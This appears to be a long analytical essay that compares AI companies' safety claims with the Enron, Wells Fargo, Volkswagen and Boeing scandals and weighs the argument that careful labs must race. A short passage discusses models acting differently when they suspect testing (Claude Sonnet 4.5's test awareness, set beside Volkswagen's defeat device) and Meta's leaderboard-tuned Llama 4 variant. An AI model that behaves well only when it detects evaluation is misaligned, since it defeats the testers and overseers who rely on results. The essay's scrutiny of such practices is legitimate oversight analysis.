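Rae and Provan think safety work may be necessary even where it prevents no injuries, because it helps an organization make sense of uncertain dangers and because the organization could not persuade outsiders to let it operate without it. Schneier has also become less critical of security theater. According to *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, he came to see that people who feel less safe than they are make bad decisions, such as refusing to fly, and that theater can correct the feeling. A member of his audience pointed out that people may stay calm after the danger has grown. This is a serious problem in AI, where a new model can make earlier reassurances out of date.

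A stronger defense of safety routines is that they build habits and expose failures, even if a company began them for show. A company that publishes a system card with every major model must have somebody write down how risky the model is. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave the wrong headline grade for alignment risk, and the company publicly corrected it 16 days after the launch. Readers had the wrong grade until then, but without the routine they would have had no grade to question.

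People can start to treat completing a safety routine as achieving safety. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting AI tests, warns that developers may present complete paperwork as proof of good testing. To guard against this, a company could hide a known flaw in a model before a red-teaming exercise and see whether the team finds it, or give its safety committee a deliberately weak argument for a release and see whether anyone objects. Airport authorities test screeners this way by sending undercover inspectors through checkpoints with fake weapons.

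## Comparing with companies whose values proved false

Investigators have searched the files of Enron, Wells Fargo, Volkswagen and Boeing far more thoroughly than anyone has yet searched an AI company's. Their findings let readers compare what staff knew before each scandal with what the public could see.

### Enron's exception for its finance chief

In July 2000 the energy company Enron issued a code of ethics with four values: respect, integrity, communication and excellence. Under integrity, Enron promised to work with customers "openly, honestly, and sincerely". Employees signed a Certificate of Compliance to confirm that, as far as they knew, they had followed the company's policies. The magazine Workforce later wrote that, taken at face value, the code seemed like a textbook model.

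Enron executives' bonuses and share options depended on the company's profits and share price. The finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that bought assets from Enron, which let the company overstate its profits and understate its debts. Enron's rules barred such a conflict of interest, but in 1999 its directors made an exception for him.

Many people knew part of this. The directors had approved the partnerships, and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, had accepted the accounting. In August 2001 a vice president, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that Enron might collapse in accounting scandals. Lay referred her concerns to a law firm that had worked on some of the deals, and the firm saw no need for a wider investigation. Outsiders had clues too. Enron had disclosed in footnotes to its financial reports that a senior officer ran partnerships that traded with the company,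 and in March 2001 *Fortune* asked how Enron made its money. Enron answered that its critics had not studied the business closely enough.

In November 2001 Enron cut its previously reported profits by nearly $600 million, and on December 2 it filed for bankruptcy. It had been the seventh-largest American company by revenue (Anderson, *Enron*, 2002). Thousands of employees lost their jobs, and many lost retirement savings held in Enron shares. Lay and the former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, denied fraud, but a jury convicted both in 2006. A court voided Lay's conviction because he died before he could appeal.

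The exception for Fastow was a better clue to Enron's values than anything in its code of ethics, because it showed what the directors did when a rule became inconvenient. A director of an AI company, or an investor in one, can ask for a list of every exception the company has made to its safety framework and who approved each one.

### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

Wells Fargo said it wanted to satisfy its customers' financial needs and help them succeed. Its branch staff had quotas, and managers pushed them to sell each household eight products. Some employees met their quotas by opening accounts without asking the customer. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of unauthorized accounts at up to 2.1 million. In 2017 the bank raised its estimate to as many as 3.5 million after reviewing more years of accounts. Both figures are upper limits, because analysts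 identified suspicious accounts partly by how little customers had used them.

Wells Fargo knew something was wrong, because it fired about 5,300 people over five years for sales-related misconduct. According to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*, the board said it did not learn this number until the authorities announced a penalty in September 2016. The directors blamed Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches. Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself* quotes their finding that she "did not like to be challenged or hear negative information" and kept the number of dismissals from them. Tolstedt's lawyers rejected the board's report. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

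For Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), a law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. But four of the bank's directors oversaw the work, and *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls such investigations only nominally independent. An AI company's review of its own incident deserves the same caution if the people who commission it may share the blame.

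Outsiders had a good clue in December 2013, almost three years before the penalty, when the *Los Angeles Times* reported that quotas were driving staff to open accounts nobody had asked for. The bank could truthfully say that it disciplined employees who broke its rules, but more than a thousand dismissals a year also suggested that the quotas were unrealistic. Wells Fargo paid $185 million in 2016 and a further $3 billion in 2020 to settle with the authorities. Wells Fargo (2017) announced that the board's pay penalties for executives came to more than $180 million. The Federal Reserve limited the bank's growth from 2018 to 2025.

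### Volkswagen's clean diesels

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars to Americans as clean. The Federal Trade Commission later objected to claims that they cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, by 90%. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017 and admitted that supervisors had realized in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet strict new American limits and sell well. Engineers then wrote software that detected the government's laboratory test from signs such as the steering wheel's position. The car ran its emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where it could emit up to 40 times the legal limit.

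Volkswagen put software that cheated on emissions tests in about 11 million cars worldwide. Some engineers had objected, but managers overruled them. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive when the scandal broke, has denied knowing about the cheating.

The official results could not have revealed the fraud, because the cars passed. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by 5 to 35 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a recall, but regulators kept testing, and the company confessed in September 2015 after they threatened not to approve its next models. The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

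### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing is the closest comparison, because it had long listed safety among its values. In 2011 it launched the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted to tell airlines that pilots would need little extra training. It added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that House investigators found Boeing had withheld crucial information from pilots, customers and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It also quotes Rick Larsen, a Democratic congressman, who said managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms to show that the production schedule came first.

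Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the plane and Boeing lost billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). The Democratic majority's staff on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee investigated and blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by managers and weak oversight by the FAA (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Boeing said it had learned many hard lessons.

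Before the crashes, outsiders could see that Boeing was racing Airbus and had promised minimal training, but not that the software relied on one sensor. Boeing had a clearer warning from a 2016 survey of employees who certified its planes on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% reported undue pressure. The public learned of the results only after the crashes.

Boeing then made changes that closely resemble those AI companies announce. It created a board safety committee, an online channel called Speak Up for reporting concerns, and the post of chief aerospace safety officer. Congress ordered an expert panel to assess whether the company's safety culture and management were working.

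### What the 2024 expert panel found

The FAA chose the panel's members, who included specialists from NASA, universities and the FAA itself. One of them, Javier de Luis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had lost his sister in one of the crashes. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and studied seven surveys by the company and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with people at Boeing and the FAA. Its results appeared in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

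The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Managers who decided people's pay and promotions could also be assigned to investigate safety reports from their own departments, so some employees hesitated to report concerns. Many doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager, but the panel could not confirm that anyone tracked those conversations. Employees who did file a report did not always learn the outcome.

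The panel paid particular attention to the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect planes on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had moved them out of the design engineers' chain of command, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings, and some employees reported being reassigned against their wishes after raising concerns. The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its measures to protect these employees' independence had worked, but Boeing supplied none.

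Safety also carried little weight in executive pay. Product safety made up a third of a component worth 15% of the company's 2022 performance score, so it counted for 5 percentage points. The annual bonus paid out at 116% of its target, so safety accounted for about 4% of the payout. The panel noted that the formula might have changed for 2023. Investors in a listed AI company can make the same calculation if it publishes its bonus formula.

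Boeing's safety policy of April 2022 said "we make safety our top priority". In August 2023 Boeing changed this to "safety is our foundation", while the FAA was proposing a rule that would require companies to call safety their highest priority. The panel did not explain the change. The new wording is vaguer, but the pay formula is much better evidence of the company's priorities than either version.

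Panel members gave more examples at a Senate hearing (Cantwell, 2024, *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*). In one survey, 95% of respondents did not know who the chief of safety was. De Luis said workers knew their production targets but looked like "deer in the headlights" when the panel asked which safety measure they were working toward.

The evidence has weaknesses. Boeing arranged the interviews, and some employees said its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The report mentions no random sample and rarely says how many people held a view. Several findings concern whether staff knew official terms such as "just culture", but a mechanic can be careful without knowing them. The findings on retaliation and pay are stronger, because they describe who had power over whom and what the company rewarded. Boeing said it had taken important steps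 toward a culture in which staff speak up.

The panel had nearly finished its work when the cover over an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight on January 5, 2024. The panel did not investigate the accident, but its members wrote that serious quality problems at Boeing had increased their concern.

### Boeing since the panel's report

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) says the agency was tracking the completion of each, but does not say how many were complete. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* lists new training for staff and managers and better confidentiality for people who use Speak Up.

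The FAA also found a clear case of the pressure the panel had worried about. BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reports that a Boeing employee pressed a co-worker acting for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule. The co-worker had already decided the plane did not meet the standards. The fine also covered other violations, some tied to the Alaska Airlines accident. Boeing paid it in January 2026, and the public found out in September.

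Boeing's figures are more encouraging but hard to interpret. Its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* shows that Speak Up reports nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, which Boeing attributes to growing trust. Reports may also have risen because staff saw more problems, or heard more about the channel after the accident. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that 79% of staff were proud to work there in November 2025, and that they wanted leaders to listen more. The announcement gives no figure for how many felt safe reporting a problem.

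The best evidence that Boeing has improved comes from a comparison it did not control alone. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates that declare some new planes safe to fly in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the FAA found similar production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, so in July it let Boeing resume issuing them for all 737 MAX and 787 planes (FAA, 2026). This is good evidence about finished planes, but it does not show whether workers with doubts would speak up, and the FAA is still assessing Boeing's safety culture.

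The FAA's own record is also a reason for caution. In *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General judged those processes ineffective. In November 2026, the inspector general announced another audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

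### Checking AI companies for the same signs

Staff in these companies faced targets they could not meet honestly. Wells Fargo's branches could not find enough willing customers, and Volkswagen's engineers could not build the engine their managers wanted. AI companies also have demanding launch dates. OpenAI employees have complained of rushed tests, and Anthropic has admitted falling behind in vetting its training environments. But there is no public evidence that staff at either company faked a safety result to meet a date, and Anthropic's freeze on changes to the environments suggests that it could change its targets. An employee can check whether a company's targets are flexible by asking what happened to the last manager who missed a launch date because of a safety test.

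Punishment for reporting bad news is easier to find. According to Fortune (2024), a Boeing engineer testified that he was told to "shut up" when he raised concerns, and a union alleged that two members got identical bad reviews after arguing with supervisors about safety. Boeing called the union's allegations unsubstantiated. Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, former employees who criticized the company could have lost their shares. OpenAI also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the company had told him that a major reason was a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with a departing colleague's warning, which would be a surprising risk to take at a company known for punishing dissent. But one senior researcher's example can't show how Anthropic treats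 junior staff.

In some of these scandals, bad news also failed to reach the people overseeing the company. Wells Fargo's directors did not know how many employees had been dismissed, and the FAA lacked information about Boeing's software. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Sam Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman replied that an outside law firm's review had found that the board did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety. That reply does not contradict Toner's account of what the board was told. A director can check for this problem by asking the head of testing directly for the worst result of the past quarter.

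Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to lower their emissions when they were being tested. The nearest public example in AI concerns quality, not safety. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 model, tuned for conversation, to a website where users compare chatbots. It ranked near the top, but Meta released a different version to the public. The website's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. Meta said it experiments with many versions, and denied training its models on test questions.

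No public evidence shows that an AI company has deliberately trained a model to behave well only when it detects a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested could distort results in a similar way, but Anthropic disclosed it, whereas Volkswagen wrote its software to deceive regulators. Outside testers can follow the West Virginia researchers' approach by testing the released model on realistic tasks through ordinary customer accounts, without warning the company.

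### Companies with the same signs and no scandal

These four companies are a biased sample because they are famous for getting caught. Large companies commonly have hard targets, and employees who warn of disaster are not rare. Looking only at scandals makes these signs seem more predictive than they are, because warnings that turn out to be wrong rarely get written about.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 large companies are hiding a serious scandal, and that 80% of those companies show the signs, compared with 30% of the rest:

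| | Signs | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden scandal | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No scandal | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 310 companies with the signs, about 5%, are hiding a scandal, compared with 0.6% of companies without them. The signs are therefore a good reason to look more closely at a company, but not enough to accuse it.

A fair comparison group would be companies of similar size in the same industry and period, chosen without regard to what happened to them later. For Wells Fargo, it would be every large American retail bank that set sales quotas in 2010. Researchers would read only documents from before the scandal, with the names removed, and record which signs each bank showed. They would then compare how many banks with and without the signs turned out to have opened unauthorized accounts.

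A federal regulator did something close to this after the Wells Fargo scandal, when it reviewed sales practices at more than 40 banks. In 2018 its head told senators that it had found some unauthorized accounts but no widespread problem. The regulator did not publish results for each bank, so outsiders cannot compare the banks' quotas with their misconduct. The review still suggests that sales pressure alone does not usually produce fraud on Wells Fargo's scale.

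Even a good comparison group may include companies that have avoided scandal only because they have not been caught yet. Volkswagen would have counted as honest for most of a decade while it was cheating on emissions tests. Random inspections of every company in the group would help, because they do not depend on a whistleblower or a lucky test.

For AI, the natural group to study is the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, since they made the same promise and nobody picked them because of how they later behaved. Researchers could record the warning signs at each company now, before anyone knows which of them will have a scandal. Twenty companies are too few for precise statistics, but a dated record would at least prevent people from deciding afterwards that the signs had been obvious.

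## Judging the argument that careful companies must race

Some frontier AI companies invoke the good-actor rationale, which holds that a careful company should stay at the frontier because less careful ones would otherwise lead. Volkswagen never defended its diesels by arguing that a dirtier company would otherwise sell them. If the rationale is right, a company can build technology it considers dangerous without betraying its espoused values, but if it is wrong, companies can use it to excuse almost anything they do to keep up.

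### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In a 2015 blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." That May, he emailed Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." The two founded OpenAI with others that December. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy for safety would not be enough.

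Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and made a similar case for their own company. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that Anthropic needed frontier models because some safety problems appear only in powerful systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using the market to push rivals toward them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down.

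In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build extremely powerful AI whether or not the careful company takes part.
2. The danger depends heavily on how carefully the leading developers work.
3. The company would be more careful than whoever would lead in its place, and would stay that way under commercial pressure.
4. At the frontier, the company can reduce the danger in ways it could not from outside.
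5. This reduction outweighs the danger the company adds by joining the race.

The benefits claimed under the fourth premise are safety research on the best models, influence on rivals and a voice in policy. The case for research is partly sound, since a weak model may never notice that it is being tested. But researchers who have access to a powerful model don't need to own it. If companies gave outside evaluators the employee-like access that Amodei recommends, more of this research could happen without another company in the race.

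### A worked example

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company stays out of the race. If it joins, it has a 40% chance of leading, and leading would cut the risk to 10%. These figures are invented, but they show which premises matter most.

| What happens if the company joins | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| It does not affect the speed of the race | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% | 16% |
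| It speeds up the race, adding 5 points in every case | 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 25% | 21% |
| It adds 5 points, and its leadership removes only 5 | 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 25% | 23% |
| It adds 5 points, but its example makes rivals 2 points safer when they lead | 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 23% | 19.8% |

Apart from its influence on rivals, the company reduces the total risk only if its chance of leading, multiplied by the reduction it would achieve as leader, exceeds the risk it adds. Here the benefit is 0.4 × 10, or 4 points, and the company adds 5 points of risk, so joining is a mistake. Reducing the risk by another 2 points through its influence on rivals would reverse that conclusion, but nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe to within 2 points.

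The calculation also looks worse when several companies make it. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, and Musk presented xAI as a safer alternative to existing developers. If three companies join and each adds 5 points, they add 15 in total, more than the 10 that even a guaranteed careful leader would remove. As Lawfare points out, each company may conclude that it should continue because it believes it is more careful than its competitors, which cannot be true of all of them.

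The choice has also changed since these companies started. Anthropic cannot undo its entry into the race, so it now has to compare staying at the frontier with slowing down, following at a distance or stopping. An argument for founding the company does not show which of these is best.

### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and started a commercial rush anyway, which supports the premise that others would have gone ahead. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and a year later it launched a model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many tests. Some people who had talked to Amodei in the company's early years said they had understood that Anthropic's releases would not push the frontier. Anthropic had never published such a promise, though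 in *Core Views on AI Safety* it said it did not want to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities.

By 2026 Anthropic was racing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which include the company's in-house chip team, its deals for $500 billion of computing and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. Both points may be true, but these activities still speed up the race, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

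Anthropic has probably sped up the race, and more in recent years than at the beginning. Nobody knows by how much, because nobody can observe what would have happened if its founders had stayed at OpenAI or its investors had invested in Google instead.

### Did rivals copy its safeguards?

The example with the clearest dates is from September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI within hours. OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so it may have been moving toward such access anyway, but Altman credited Amodei with the proposal.

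Safety frameworks are a more ambiguous example. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed the next May. Anthropic probably helped establish the practice, but METR had also promoted the idea and governments were asking for such policies. Rivals can also copy weaker promises. OpenAI added an exception to its framework for when competitors are reckless, six months after Anthropic had widened its own exception. There is no proof that OpenAI was copying, but if similar timing counts as evidence of a race to the top, it should also count as evidence that companies copy each other's weaker promises.

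Mowshowitz argues that a company running both races draws its rivals into both, and that the practices at "the top" are still badly inadequate. He also warns that candidates may praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other employers about how much recruits care about it. Even so, that mistake could lead an employer to adopt a useful safeguard.

### Did Anthropic use its lead for caution?

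Anthropic has given up some of its lead, for example by holding back Mythos Preview and delaying its next training run. In October Amodei gave Calvin a longer list of sacrifices, including adopting strict biological safeguards, supporting California's SB 53, refusing the Pentagon's terms and deciding not to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sacrificed a lot, but thinks other considerations forced several of these choices.

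Whether this is enough depends mostly on how hard the technical problem is. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. A careful company could make good use of a few months' lead if Amodei is right. But if Lifland is right, no company can get far enough ahead to solve the problem alone, and a lead would be useful mainly for helping to bring about an international agreement.

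Anthropic has also not settled how important it is to lead. Calvin's list quotes the company as saying "you can't do safety from second place." But in a footnote to his November essay, Amodei wrote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. On that view, Anthropic could tolerate falling somewhat behind.

### A voice in policy

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is good evidence that a frontier company can help pass a safety law, but its leaked draft of a federal bill is evidence that it can also use its influence to weaken one. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the government to block a dangerous model. In the same piece, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says that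 congressional offices had asked what the company's proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted.

Amodei later agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. In November he wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or the draft may never have fully expressed it. Either way, how much the public benefits from a company's access to lawmakers depends on what the company asks for, so outsiders should read its draft bills before counting that access in its favor.

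### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible.

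Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports. He did not think the company was clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that senior staff at AI companies worry more about extinction than junior staff do. In his view, developers carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals.

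The exchange is good evidence that some Anthropic staff sincerely hold the good-actor rationale, because they repeated it alongside admissions that embarrassed their employer. But those admissions weaken the argument. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, a careful leader may reduce the risk by much less than the 10 points in the example. Staying at Anthropic is still consistent with Hubinger's view if he thinks a small reduction is better than none. Marks's two reasons are hard to separate from outside, because a company would train the next model whether it feared reckless rivals or wanted those rivals' customers.

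*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." Later that month, the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Amodei replied that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic (*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res, 2026). Coxon disavowed that claim almost immediately.

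### Calls to slow down together

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that three months before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI said that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* explains that Anthropic wanted a way to slow or pause development in case AI began improving itself faster than society could cope with.

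In July, employees of several companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter does not commit any company to using these tools to slow down. A copy of the signatory list posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 people on July 28, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared their employers' reaction. By the next day, the total had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

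*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, then developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the other steps need partners. Musk responded, "Dario is right." President Trump rejected the idea and, Grech reports, called its premise a "sick conspiracy."

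A company can sincerely want to slow down, but only on the condition that others do too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every developer to pause training for six months. Lawfare notes that tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. A conditional offer to pause could solve this problem if it specified which other companies had to join, how long the pause would last and who would check that they complied. Without those terms, every company can say that it is waiting for the rest.

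*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by GovAI, describes four ways AI companies could coordinate a pause. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance on conditions for pausing together, or let one auditor test all their models and pause if any model failed. A law could also require the tests and the pause. A journalist can ask a company that calls for coordination which of these it would accept.

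Companies also disagree with their critics about whether to wait for partners. Anthropic argues in its *2028* paper that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how large the lead would be, how long it would last and how it would lead to military domination. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

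The need to stay ahead of China does not by itself justify a race between American companies, since they could all slow down a little and keep their lead. Soares argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence also has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. One can check whether a company meets this duty by comparing the money and lobbying it puts into making a joint slowdown possible with what it spends on the race.

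### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of academics, campaigners and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI after warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, staff and the public, but has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation."

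*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety organized the statement, and that the signatories included AI safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. A group this mixed is unlikely to share one political motive. But some signatories run AI businesses, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI. Many of the others are eminent in fields such as mathematics and law, which does not make them experts on Anthropic's safeguards.

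The specific charges are stronger than the conclusion. Anthropic did drop its pause commitment, but it announced this publicly and gave reasons, so "quietly" is unfair. It also asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, but it later backed SB 53 when, Amodei says, doing so was politically dangerous for the company. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) complains of a "disconnect" between the company's branding and its conduct. Amodei had answered much of this in his October reply to Calvin, where he defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary for flexibility and admitted some mistakes.

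The statement does not answer the good-actor rationale, because a company can be unsafe and still be safer than whoever would replace it. To answer it, the signatories would need to show that Anthropic's racing adds more danger than its caution removes, or that Anthropic has a better option than racing. But being the most careful of several reckless companies would not entitle Anthropic to call itself safe.

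### Does feeling good make people careless?

Moral licensing is the proposed tendency to behave worse after establishing that one is good. Psychologists have suggested that a good deed may earn moral credit that seems to offset a later bad one, or may serve as a credential that makes a later, doubtful act look innocent. In a 2001 experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, participants who were given a chance to reject sexist statements were then more willing to favor a man for a stereotypically male job.

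Moral licensing might lead someone who joined an AI company to make AI safe to see a rushed launch as responsible because responsible people approved it. According to a commentator quoted in White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, Anthropic believes it alone is worried enough about superintelligence, and this belief "excuses decision after decision". This is one observer's guess about what other people think, and the evidence for moral licensing is weaker than its fame suggests.

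*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a person who had just been reminded of their goodness would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The studies averaged only 81 participants, but a study needs about 330 to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. Published studies also found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers or journals left disappointing results unpublished.

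In *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for missing results in two ways. One correction left an effect of 0.18, and the other left no detectable effect. Blanken and colleagues had tried three times to replicate an influential study in which people who wrote about their own good qualities gave less to charity. All three attempts failed, including one with 940 participants.

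*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) may explain some of the disagreement. Across 111 experiments, the licensing effect was 0.61 when somebody had observed the participants' good behavior and 0.14 when nobody had. This suggests that licensing has more to do with reputation than with self-image. If so, a company known for safety would be at more risk of licensing than one that did the same work unnoticed.

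The most relevant experiment is reported in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 people online to transcribe short texts, and told some of them that the employer would give money to charity. Workers could cheat by taking their pay without doing the work, for instance by marking a readable text as unreadable. The share of workers who cheated was about 20% higher, in relative terms, among those who heard about the charity. These were temporary workers doing small tasks for an employer they never met, so an engineer who has spent years on AI safety may react quite differently.

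Nobody has published a test of moral licensing on the staff of AI companies. A company could run one by asking randomly chosen employees to describe the company's safety achievements, asking the rest about something neutral, and then having everyone judge the same doubtful launch. The test would need about 330 people to detect the average effect that Blanken and colleagues found. That is most of the 373 full-time safety staff Olson counted at four companies, but other employees could take part.

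Even a clear result would not refute the good-actor rationale. People can believe something true for a bad reason, and Anthropic's employees would have a financial interest in the argument whether or not it was correct. Its critics can also be biased, especially if they work for rivals or have publicly committed to a pause. Possible bias is a reason to give less weight to a company's own estimates, such as how much safer it would be for that company to lead, and to look for evidence that does not depend on them.

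### Promises that would test the argument

Outsiders have no way to verify Amodei's promise to stop if he ever lost his belief that AI can be built safely. They could learn more if a company committed itself in advance to something they could check:

| Claim | Commitment | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would continue regardless | Pause for three months if named rivals do too and an outside evaluator confirms it | The rivals accept |
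| The company is more careful than its rivals | Let an outside evaluator compare their safeguards every year and publish the result | A rival is at least as careful |
| Rivals copy its safeguards | Name the safeguards it expects them to adopt, with dates | Few rivals adopt them in time |
| It will use a lead for caution | Spend half of any lead over three months on safety before training a stronger model | It trains the stronger model without waiting |
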